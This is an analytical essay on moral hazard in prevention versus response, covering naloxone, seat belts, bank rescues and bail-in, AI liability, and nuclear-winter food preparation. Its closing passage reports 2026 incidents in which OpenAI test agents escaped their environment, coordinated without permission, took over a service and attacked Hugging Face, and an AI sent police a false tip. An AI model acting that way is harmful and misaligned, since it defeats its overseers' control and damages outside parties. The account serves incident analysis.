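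Other researchers have followed individual drug users, which avoids the difficulty of comparing states. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants in programmes that give people naloxone to take home. None of the five studies that measured heroin use found an overall increase, but few of them accounted for other changes in the participants' lives.

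*Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) compared how often 189 people in Melbourne reported injecting drugs before and after naloxone training, adjusting for changes in housing, income, drug treatment and recent overdoses. Injecting fell by an estimated 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 31% fall to a 20% rise. Even a 20% rise would outweigh the benefit only if naloxone reduced the risk of death per injection by less than about 17%. The study relied on self-reports, and it could not show whether participants' friends took more risks because someone nearby had naloxone.

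Drug users also have a strong reason not to rely on naloxone, because it brings on sudden withdrawal. In interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who had experienced this described severe nausea and pain, and said they would go to great lengths to avoid it. All participants denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, though some thought others might.

For naloxone, the evidence fits no offset or a small partial one much better than a full offset.

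### Seat belts and Peltzman's full offset

Doleac explained the idea behind the naloxone study to CNN (2018) by comparing naloxone with seat belts, which may encourage reckless driving. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether seat belts have this effect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) list everyday examples of the same behaviour, such as parents paying less attention to a baby in a bath seat designed to prevent drowning.

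In the 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, padded instrument panels, stronger windshields and other safety features in new cars. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975 and concluded that the rules had not reduced total deaths, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In Peltzman's account, drivers trade safety against other things they want, such as a faster journey. When a car protects them better, they can drive faster at the same risk to themselves. Fewer people die inside cars, but more pedestrians and cyclists die, and the two changes cancel out.

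A driver who uses the extra protection to go faster gets a shorter trip but endangers pedestrians, who gain nothing in return. Even if total deaths stayed the same, the rules would therefore have shifted some of the harm to people outside the car. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) makes the same point.

Peltzman inferred this from national trends in deaths, and later researchers with better data mostly disagreed. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used detailed records of vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978, and associated the federal standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths. It also linked them to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from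 the safety features was much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with more detailed data and found little or no offset.

Mandatory seat belt laws allowed a more direct test. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, combined state data on belt use and traffic deaths from 1983 to 1997. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises. They found no significant sign of this. The laws were associated with 4–6% fewer deaths among people in cars.

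Cohen and Einav also found that seat belts saved significantly fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had estimated. The pedestrian data do not support risk compensation as the explanation. Instead, the most reckless drivers may have been the least likely to obey the laws.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the 4–6% figure and then added 22 years of data. With the added data, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among people in cars, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. The evidence on cars is therefore consistent with riskier driving offsetting some of the benefit of seat belts, but a full offset is very unlikely.

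### When other people bear the harm

Drug users and drivers bear most of the harm from their own risk-taking, which gives them a reason to stay careful. Doleac and Mukherjee cite two cases in which more of the harm falls on others and behaviour changed much more. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found that car insurance, which pays for damage a driver would otherwise cover, caused a large increase in traffic deaths. Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006) found that better HIV treatment more than doubled recipients' number of sexual partners and contributed to a large rise in new infections.

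But self-interest does not always prevent risk compensation. Other research that Doleac and Mukherjee cite found that men without HIV also took more sexual risks once treatment made infection less dangerous, even though they would suffer the infection themselves. A company whose failures mostly harm other people has even less reason to be careful, so the small offsets among drivers and drug users are a poor guide to how it would respond to better protection.

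## Bank rescues and AI liability: who pays when a firm fails

When a bank fails, its shareholders can lose only the money they invested. Its creditors, its depositors or the public bear any further losses. Shareholders in an AI developer that causes a disaster are similarly protected. Governments have long tried to limit the damage from bank failures without encouraging banks to take more risk, so banking shows how firms behave when they expect someone else to pay. If the failure is a bank's collapse, rules that make banks safer are prevention, and a rescue or an orderly closure is response.

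### Why governments rescue banks

Banks borrow money that they may have to repay at any moment and lend it for years. If depositors and other creditors all want their money at once, the bank has to sell its assets quickly and cheaply. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial rules among 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) describes how the disorderly failure of a large bank destroys value, leads to long and costly lawsuits and can spread to other banks. To avoid this, governments may give a failing bank new capital or guarantee its debts.

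Creditors who expect a rescue charge a bank less interest and pay less attention to what it does with their money. Suppose a bank owes $100 billion, has a 2% chance of failing each year, and would repay only half its debt if it failed. Its creditors expect to lose $1 billion a year and will charge at least that much extra interest. If they think there is a 95% chance that the government would rescue the bank and repay them in full, their expected loss falls to $50 million. If the bank then doubles its chance of failing by making riskier loans, its yearly interest bill rises by only $50 million, instead of the $1 billion it would rise without the expected rescue, and the shareholders keep the extra profit if the loans do well.

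This cheap borrowing is a subsidy, even in years when no bank needs a rescue. The IMF's *Big Banks Benefit From Government Subsidies* (2014) estimated that in 2012 it was worth up to $70 billion for the largest banks in the United States and up to $300 billion for those in the euro area. The low end of the American estimate was $15 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *International Monetary Fund*, so the subsidy was large but its size is very uncertain.

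In theory, a guarantee could also make a bank more careful. It lets the bank borrow more cheaply, which raises profits and gives the owners more to lose if the bank fails. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, only data can show which effect is larger.

Researchers have studied this question in Germany, where savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001 after a lawsuit. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-taking* found that these banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while German banks that had never had the guarantees did not. In the working-paper version, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, the average loan shrank by 17.2% and the remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest. But *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* found that after the guarantees ended, the savings banks'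 borrowing costs rose, their businesses became less valuable, and they took more risk.

Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, used the fact that regional politics affected which German banks received a rescue but not how risky the banks were. In a later version, *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, a large increase in the expected chance of a rescue raised a bank's probability of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. Most of this evidence suggests that banks take more risk when they expect a rescue. The exception is a warning that withdrawing a guarantee can also lead banks to take more risk if it leaves their owners with less to lose.

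### How bail-in works

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on reforms meant to keep a failing bank's services running at its investors' expense. A resolution plan sets out how the authorities would take over the bank and stabilise it or wind it down. Under bail-in, shareholders lose their investment first. Creditors then absorb the remaining losses and become the new owners.

For example, a bank might have assets of 100, financed with 75 of deposits, 15 of bonds and 10 from shareholders. If it loses 12 on bad loans, it has assets of 88 but owes 90.

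In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court freezes the bank's debts and an administrator sells its assets. If a hurried sale brings in only 70, the total loss grows to 30. Depositors or their insurer lose 5, even if they rank ahead of the bondholders. Businesses can't pay their staff from frozen accounts, and the low sale prices may make other banks with similar assets look insolvent too.

In a bailout, the government buys new shares for 10. The bank then has assets of 98 and debts of 90, so its shares are worth 8. Even if the old shareholders lose everything, taxpayers have paid 10 for shares worth 8, and the bondholders have lost nothing.

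In a bail-in, the authorities take control of the bank over a weekend, value its assets and cancel the old shares. They write off 2 of the 15 owed to bondholders to cover the rest of the loss and convert another 8 into new shares. The bank now owes 75 to depositors and 5 to bondholders, against assets of 88. It reopens on Monday under new managers, probably with central bank loans to cover withdrawals, and then has to restructure its business.

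| Who bears the loss | Bankruptcy with a hurried sale | Bailout | Bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bondholders | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Depositors or their insurer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 12 |

A bail-in limits the damage from a bank's failure as well as a bailout does, but bondholders pay instead of taxpayers. Bondholders who expect this when they lend will charge a risky bank more. International standards therefore require the largest banks to have enough equity and suitable bonds to absorb their losses and restore their capital.

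### Did the reforms reduce moral hazard?

In its final evaluation, the FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and the risk of a wider crisis without serious side effects. Market prices partly support this. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) used the prices of debt, shares and share options to estimate how likely investors thought the government was to rescue a very large American bank if it became insolvent. Before the 2008 crisis, investors saw about a 5% chance of no rescue, according to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025). Afterwards they saw a 10% to 20% chance of no rescue, so they still considered a rescue about 87% likely on average.

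Creditors lose money only when there is no rescue, so if the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to 13%, their expected loss becomes 2.6 times as large. Berndt and colleagues found that, for a given risk of insolvency, these banks' wholesale borrowing costs rose by roughly 170%. For the example bank with $100 billion of debt, doubling the risk of failure would now add $130 million a year to its interest bill instead of $50 million. That is still far below the extra $1 billion it would pay if nobody expected a rescue.

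The FSB helped design the reforms it was evaluating, and it acknowledged that its evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through resolution. Its 2020 draft was less encouraging in places, reporting that large banks' borrowing advantage had fallen since 2012 but was not significantly below its pre-crisis level, and that governments were still using public money to support failing banks, mainly small and medium-sized ones.

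### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

The first large test came in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank served technology firms and their investors, and many of its deposits exceeded the insured limit. On March 8 it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when California closed the bank on March 10. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), American rules did not require the bank to issue bonds that could absorb its losses. The bank had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and officials were still reviewing it when the bank failed.

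The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) at first planned to pay insured depositors in full and give the others part of their money within a week. Two days later, fearing runs on other banks, officials used an emergency exception to protect every depositor. Shareholders still lost their investment, and most senior executives lost their jobs. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits would cost $14.2 billion, which the law required it to recover from other banks.

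The FSB acknowledges that this raises concerns about moral hazard, since large depositors may now expect the same protection elsewhere. But the uninsured depositors had done little to restrain the bank beforehand. They had good reason to watch it closely, yet the run began only the day before it closed.

The authorities were much better prepared for Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had worked on a bail-in with foreign authorities for months and was ready to carry it out by Sunday, March 19. The bail-in would have turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds and similar instruments into capital. The bank would have reopened with capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require.

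Instead, the government arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse. Shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Investors in a riskier type of bond lost about 16 billion francs, although bondholders normally lose money only after shareholders have lost everything. Holders of the ordinary bail-in bonds lost nothing. The central bank offered two credit lines of up to 100 billion francs each, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets after the first 5 billion. UBS gave up this guarantee in August, and Credit Suisse repaid its emergency loans. Taxpayers therefore carried the risk for almost five months but did not have to pay.

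The Swiss authorities feared that a bail-in so soon after the American failures would disrupt markets around the world. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse, even if it had plenty of capital. A bail-in also raised legal problems, because American investors held many of the bonds and converting these into shares had to comply with US securities law. However, 13 large investors told the FSB that the market had mostly expected a bail-in and that they saw Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to that bank.

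The FSB concluded that its framework was sound, because FINMA could have carried out the bail-in and would have done so if the merger talks had failed. The planning was useful as a fallback. But bail-in reduces moral hazard only if creditors believe the authorities will use it, and EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* had already questioned whether governments would "have the resolve". According to GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*, the central banker Agustín Carstens called the performance of the resolution frameworks "mixed" and pointed out that both countries had used public support.

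The FSB (2026) reported in January that 29 of the world's most important banks were still improving their crisis plans. The remaining problems included funding a bank during resolution and carrying out a bail-in across borders, both of which had come up at Credit Suisse. European authorities have moved from writing plans to testing them. Most banks there are close to meeting the authorities' expectations, according to A&O Shearman's *SRB resolvability assessment of banking union banks in 2025* (2026).

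The disappointing response to one bank's failure has led the Swiss government to propose both more prevention and more preparation for the next one. The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) proposed that the most important Swiss banks finance their stakes in foreign subsidiaries entirely with shareholders' capital, so that a loss abroad would be less likely to weaken the parent bank. One aim, Bahar (2026) explains, is to make both resolution and state intervention less likely. The upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 in September for a 90% requirement, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026), and a lower-house committee backed the same figure in November, according to *Lex UBS* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council (2026) has also consulted on better crisis preparation, more powers for FINMA and wider access to central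 bank loans.

### What liability would change for AI developers

Even without a rescue, an AI developer can avoid paying for part of the losses it causes, because no company can pay more than it has. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this AI's judgment-proof problem. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The largest technology companies might be able to pay the first amount, but none could pay the second.

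In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer can pay at most $25 billion, and its model could cause either an accident costing $10 billion or a disaster costing $100 billion. The developer would bear a quarter of the loss from the disaster, as in the expected-loss model at the start. The table shows how much it would save on average by reducing the chance of each event by one percentage point, assuming courts hold it responsible. A developer that cared only about money would spend no more than that amount on the reduction.

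| Arrangement | Saving for a $10 billion accident | Saving for a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society, for comparison | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Ordinary liability | $100 million | $250 million |
| Other developers pay what this one cannot | $100 million | $250 million, plus $750 million for the others |
| Compulsory insurance for the first $50 billion, with premiums that follow risk | $100 million | $750 million |
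| The same insurance with a fixed premium | Nothing | $250 million |
| Damages capped at $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Government pays all damages above $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |

Ordinary liability gives a developer enough reason to prevent accidents but far too little to prevent disasters. Even the incentive to prevent accidents depends on courts finding the developer responsible, and California's suit against OpenAI may help test whether they will.

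Friedman's proposal would make all frontier AI companies pay for damage that the responsible company cannot cover. That company would still escape paying for the excess, but its rivals would have a reason to watch it, share safety tools and agree on common standards. However, if ten rivals share the cost, each gains only a tenth of the benefit of monitoring and may leave the work to the others. They would also need some way to inspect a competitor's models. Other banks, for example, had to pay for Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured deposits but had no authority over how it was run.

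Under the proposal, riskier companies would pay a larger share. Friedman suggests estimating risk from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, which mostly measure how big a company is. A large developer that spent heavily on safety would pay no less unless the formula also accounted for safeguards.

Friedman says the simplest way to limit moral hazard is to make other companies pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous company acquire the developer's staff and technology. This resembles the argument for rescuing banks and has the same drawback. If the other companies started paying once damages reached $5 billion, the developer's saving would fall to $50 million for either event, the same as with a cap. Friedman suggests treating the payments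 as loans that the responsible company must repay. Another option, based on bank resolution, is to take the company away from its shareholders while its safety staff keep working.

A cap on damages has the same effect on a developer as a public indemnity, in which the government pays above a limit, but the rest of the loss falls on victims under a cap and on taxpayers under an indemnity. Caps are usually defended on the grounds that unlimited liability would scare investors and insurers away from a useful industry. The American nuclear industry has worked under such a compromise since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators must carry insurance and now share the cost of damage above what it covers, and the law limits their total liability. A government could restore some of the lost incentive to prevent failures by charging developers for an indemnity according to their risk, or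 by refusing to provide one without adequate safeguards.

### When insurance makes firms more careful

Insurance can make people less careful. Cohen and Dehejia, for example, linked car insurance to a rise in traffic deaths. But an insurer can also make its customers more careful if it checks how they behave and sets their premiums accordingly. The best evidence for this in banking comes from Dam and Koetter. In their German data, moral hazard fell when the authorities intervened directly against a bank's management and, to a lesser extent, when they imposed penalties. Warnings made no difference. This suggests that an insurer would need the power to raise an AI developer's premium, demand changes or withdraw cover, rather than just give advice.

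Compulsory insurance would give that last threat force, because a developer without cover could not legally release its model. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and AI has caused no disasters on this scale. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same, so neither has a financial reason to prevent the accidents its policy covers. Friedman mentions commercial insurance for AI catastrophes only as something that might become available.

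AI companies could instead insure each other, as many of the largest American law firms do. Friedman suggests giving basic cover to developers that meet minimum safety standards and more cover to those that do more. AI companies understand the technology better than outside insurers, so they could probably judge each other's precautions better. But they might agree on standards that suit all of them, since the public would still bear any loss larger than the whole group could pay.

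Insurance and shared liability raise the limit on what a developer or its industry can pay, but liability cannot deter losses beyond that limit. A developer might pay no damages for a catastrophe that destroyed the courts and insurers. To prevent losses of that size, governments have to set requirements that apply before a model's release, much as bank regulators require capital before a bank gets into trouble.

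## Food for a nuclear winter: preparing for a catastrophe that must not happen

Bank failures are common enough that researchers can study how banks behave when they expect a rescue. A full-scale nuclear war has never happened and could kill billions of people, which makes it the closest parallel to the worst outcomes people fear from AI. If the war itself is the failure, arms control and diplomacy are prevention, and feeding the survivors is response.

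A nuclear war between the United States and Russia would set many cities on fire. The smoke could rise high enough to block much of the world's sunlight for five to ten years, causing a nuclear winter in which harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how severe the cooling would be. *Food without sun* estimates that in a five-year winter only about 10% of people would survive on conventional food, assuming that countries kept trading but gave no aid and did not fight over the remaining food.

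### Growing food with little sunlight

The engineer David Denkenberger estimates that storing enough food for everyone would cost tens of trillions of dollars. Buying it quickly would also raise prices for people who are already hungry. Denkenberger, Joshua Pearce and a non-profit called the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) propose preparing to produce "resilient foods", which need little or no sunlight. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes the main ones. Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light, and simple greenhouses might still work in the tropics. Mushrooms grow on dead wood, and factories can turn plant fibre into sugar. Some edible bacteria feed on natural gas, and companies already sell them as animal feed.

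Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, examined whether the United States could feed itself this way if every crop died at once. If that happened just before the autumn harvest, stored food would last 21 to 22 months, provided people ate 2,100 calories a day and stopped using crops for livestock feed or fuel. In that time, the country would have to build about $530 billion worth of factories to grow bacteria on natural gas. Richards thinks this is probably possible, with little room for error. But Richards assumes undamaged industry, which a country would not have after a nuclear attack, and few countries store as much food per person as the United States.

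### What preparation would cost

The factories would be built only after the catastrophe, so preparing now means paying for plans, experiments and pilot plants. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) estimated that this would cost roughly $20 million to $230 million in total. They considered a sudden 10% fall in world food production, which they thought had about a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 500 million people on average. They estimated that preparing for it would cost between $0.30 and $400 per life saved.

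A rough calculation shows how the cost per life saved can be so low. A 1% yearly chance of 500 million deaths is an average of 5 million deaths a year. Suppose a written plan costs $5 million, stays useful for ten years and raises the chance of feeding everyone by three percentage points. It then saves an average of 150,000 lives a year, or 1.5 million over the decade, at about $3 each. These figures all fall within the ranges that Denkenberger and Pearce used. The result depends heavily on the three percentage points, which are a judgement because nobody has tried such a plan.

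For the United States alone, Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) estimated in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* that alternate food interventions would cost at most $20,000 per life saved. They assumed a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation there.

The 2022 paper compared resilient foods with research on AI safety and found that the next dollar would very probably do more good if spent on resilient foods. One version of its model relied on a survey sent to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes. Only eight replied, and four of those had ties to ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result in favour of resilient foods.

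### The case for concentrating on prevention

*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who want to reduce nuclear risk should try to prevent any use of nuclear weapons rather than prepare for the aftermath. Money and political effort are limited, and the MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of this work, had decided to leave the field. In the comments, the essay's author also worried about moral hazard. If governments prepare for nuclear winter, escalation may seem "not quite as scary and unthinkable anymore", and people may try less hard to prevent it.

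There is little sign so far that food research has taken money from prevention. Denkenberger and colleagues report that efforts to prevent nuclear war receive billions of dollars a year, while direct spending on resilient foods had totalled less than $1 million. Even the $100 million they propose would be small next to government spending on prevention, though it could matter more to private donors. An ALLFED staff member also replied that the two kinds of work need different people, such as civil engineers for preparation and policy experts for prevention. The essay's author disagreed, arguing that preparation needs policymakers and activists too.

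The worry about moral hazard is harder to dismiss. If nuclear winter is real, a country that launched a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation could still starve. Resilient foods would remove part of this deterrent. But they would not protect anyone from the explosions, so two nuclear powers could still destroy each other's cities.

The people who want to prepare for nuclear winter also want fewer nuclear weapons. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities*, argue that 100 warheads are enough to deter an attack and that using more would badly damage even the country that fired them.

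### Civil defence in the 1980s

Governments and protesters had a similar dispute in the early 1980s over shelters and evacuation. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years on civil defence, mostly on plans to evacuate cities in a crisis. Supporters said this would save lives if deterrence failed. They also feared that the Soviet Union, which had a larger programme, could threaten war more confidently if Americans had no protection. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could survive if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

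Physicians for Social Responsibility answered that such plans made nuclear war more likely by making it look survivable. Other critics warned that the Soviet Union might mistake an evacuation for preparation to attack. In Britain, the historian E. P. Thompson attacked the government's advice booklet *Protect and Survive* in a pamphlet called *Protest and Survive*. The government called off a national civil defence exercise in 1982 after many local councils refused to take part.

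Neither side had much evidence about how leaders would behave. Congress gave the American programme far less than the administration wanted, so nobody learned whether a large one would have made presidents bolder. Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population, but it has no nuclear weapons, so it couldn't show whether shelters make leaders more reckless with them. The Soviet programme did not lead to a nuclear war, but it could still have made Soviet leaders more willing to take risks. Even the public's behaviour was uncertain. In Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the US Office of Technology Assessment asked whether people would "really react as planned" in the computer models of an attack.

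Resilient foods avoid one of these problems, because a factory that grows bacteria doesn't look like preparation for an attack. But they might still make leaders less afraid of war.

### How Denkenberger reached 1%

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to measure the moral hazard. They thought leaders deciding whether to launch would hardly consider famine in other countries, so they looked at the size of arsenals instead. In their calculation, they treated the discovery of nuclear winter in the 1980s as the opposite of a food plan, because it made nuclear war look much worse.

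Before the discovery of nuclear winter, people expected a nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions. Afterwards they expected about ten times as many deaths, which the paper counts as an increase of 1,000%. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% while the Cold War lasted. The paper assumes that the damage they could do fell by only about 10%, because the weapons removed would have hit less populated places. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives an elasticity of 0.01, meaning that a 1% change in the expected harm changes the damage arsenals could do by 0.01% in the opposite direction. The paper concludes that moral hazard would reduce the benefit of preparation by about 1%.

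Nuclear winter research was probably not the only reason for the 20% fall. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cited the research as a reason for cutting weapons, but the Soviet Union was also running out of money. The first studies appeared in 1983, and the world's stockpile kept growing until about 1986. The paper cites an article called *Chinese nuclear forces, 2018* for the 20% figure, an unlikely source for Soviet and American stockpiles. If the research caused only a quarter of the fall, the elasticity would be about 0.0025. But arsenals might have kept growing without the research, in which case its effect was larger than 20%.

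The assumption that 20% fewer weapons would cause 10% less damage is plausible, but it is a guess. Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* notes that leadership and military command targets are mostly in cities. Planners with fewer weapons would probably keep aiming at those targets, so the fires would shrink by a smaller percentage than the arsenals.

Running the ratio in reverse is also a problem. A tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, but reversing it takes a fall of only 90%. With an elasticity of 0.01, a 90% fall in expected deaths would raise the damage by only 0.9%. But if leaders went back to their earlier behaviour, the damage would rise from 90 to 100, or about 11%.

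The table corrects this using the assumption that every tenfold change in the deaths leaders expect changes the damage by the same proportion. It shows deaths for a war that would kill 100 people without preparation.

| Real cut in deaths from preparation | Cut that leaders believe in | Rise in damage from larger arsenals | Deaths with preparation | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
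| 90% | 90% | 11% | 11 | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.6% | 71 | 4% |
| 30% | 90% | 11% | 78 | 26% |
| 3% | 90% | 11% | 108 | More than all of it |

The loss is still small when leaders judge the preparation correctly, but preparation becomes dangerous when they greatly overestimate how well it would work. An untested written plan might cut deaths by only 3%, and if it convinced leaders that nearly everyone would survive, it would do more harm than good. Pilot plants and honest tests would therefore make preparation safer as well as more useful.

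Besides the 1% figure, Denkenberger and colleagues used an average loss of 4% in one version of their model, to allow for uncertainty, and 0.4% in the other, on the grounds that the Soviet Union cut its arsenal partly because it was bankrupt.

Leaders might also react by changing their conventional forces rather than the number of warheads. In the model in *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, a higher risk of nuclear war sometimes lets a country defend itself with fewer conventional forces, because an attacker has more to fear. In other cases, the country needs more conventional forces to convince the attacker that it would fight back. Making nuclear war less frightening could therefore increase or reduce conventional arms, depending on what deters attackers.

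### Can anyone measure the effect?

Denkenberger posted the calculation in reply to the essay, but the essay's author rejected the whole approach. The author argued that nobody knows how much of the fall in arsenals came from nuclear winter research, or what would have happened if governments had prepared for nuclear winter in the 1980s. Fear of the consequences might also restrain leaders during a crisis, even if they don't consciously think about famine. On this view, a figure of 1% implies more certainty than any calculation could provide.

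The objection about crises is the most important, because the calculation covers only the size of arsenals, not the chance that someone uses them. If preparation cut the deaths from a war by 30%, the chance of war would have to rise by 43% to cancel the benefit, for example from 0.6% a year, about the average in the paper's models, to 0.86%. Research on seaweed and bacteria seems unlikely to cause a rise that large. But nobody could detect such a rise, because it would mean one war every 116 years on average instead of one every 167. Denkenberger also compared resilient foods to seat belts, but researchers can measure how seat belts affect deaths because car crashes are common.

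The same lack of evidence weakens the essay's claim that preparation might do more harm than good. The essay acknowledges that it relies on intuition about moral hazard, and accepts that a cost-effectiveness estimate can be informative when the result is very large and holds up under different assumptions. The break-even figure of 43% is useful here because readers only have to judge whether the moral hazard could be that large, without knowing its actual size.

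The author also replied that food is only one of many needs after a nuclear war. Governments, trade and financial systems could break down, and nobody has shown how to prepare for most of this. Food would still be worth having, but it might save far fewer people than the estimates suggest. If it cut deaths by only 10%, an 11% rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

### Volcanoes, asteroids and bad harvests

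Denkenberger and the ALLFED staff member both answered that resilient foods would also help after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. Preparing for an eruption does not make one more likely, so moral hazard cannot reduce this part of the benefit.

The strength of this answer to the objection depends on the size of the disaster. In a 2016 study, Denkenberger and Pearce estimated the yearly chances of several events that could cut world food production by about 10%: about 1% for extreme weather on several continents, 0.2% for accidental full-scale nuclear war, and 0.1% for an eruption like Mount Tambora's in 1815, which caused famines the following year. Nuclear war makes up only about 15% of the combined chance, although they could not estimate the chance of a regional nuclear war. For these smaller shocks, Denkenberger and colleagues put the average loss from moral hazard at 2%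 in one version of their model and 0.04% in the other.

Nuclear war accounts for a much larger share of the risk of disasters that block most of the sunlight, because eruptions and asteroids large enough to do this are rarer. The reply about volcanoes is therefore weaker for a true nuclear winter. But much of the preparation is the same as for smaller shocks, so a government could justify it by those alone. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest paying for it from humanitarian aid, which totals about $30 billion a year, because a 10% food shortfall would hit the poorest people hardest.

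The essay also described preparation as less worrying when governments present it as general resilience, since that framing doesn't suggest they have made nuclear war much less harmful. An agriculture ministry could test bacterial protein and seaweed farms as insurance against failed harvests. Military leaders would still know about the work but have less reason to overestimate how many people it could save after a nuclear war.

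## The AI incidents of 2026: what response achieved and what followed

The AI failures of 2026 did little enough harm that people can learn from them, and the companies involved have explained several in detail. People in AI safety call such a failure a warning shot, meaning one serious enough to prompt better prevention but mild enough to survive. A skilful response could make the failure look harmless, so that nobody bothers to prevent the next one. But prevention may also depend on response, because somebody has to investigate a failure before anyone can fix its causes.

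The three incidents differ in useful ways, though they are too few to settle the question. In the first, AI agents broke into another company's systems. In the second, an AI model sent the police a false tip. In the third, programmers hurried to fix two flaws in software that runs much of the web.

| Stage | Hugging Face break-in | False tip in Philadelphia | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 8: agents get out of OpenAI's test environment. July 11: they enter Hugging Face's main systems | July 18 | Researchers find the flaws in AI-assisted audits |
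| Detection | Hugging Face by July 13, OpenAI on July 19 | By October 7 | Before the fixes on October 21 |
| Containment | Hugging Face on July 13, OpenAI from July 19 to 29 | The tip ends up marked as spam | Major sites limit access |
| Notification | Hugging Face goes public on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | Police on October 7, the public on October 9 | Word leaks early |
| Repair | Hugging Face rebuilds affected machines by July 16; OpenAI is still upgrading in late August | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal tests | Emergency fixes on October 21 |

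### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

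OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop the test. A week later, the agents crashed an internal service by overloading it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the service, so they shut it down and closed the security hole they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents were exchanging messages again.

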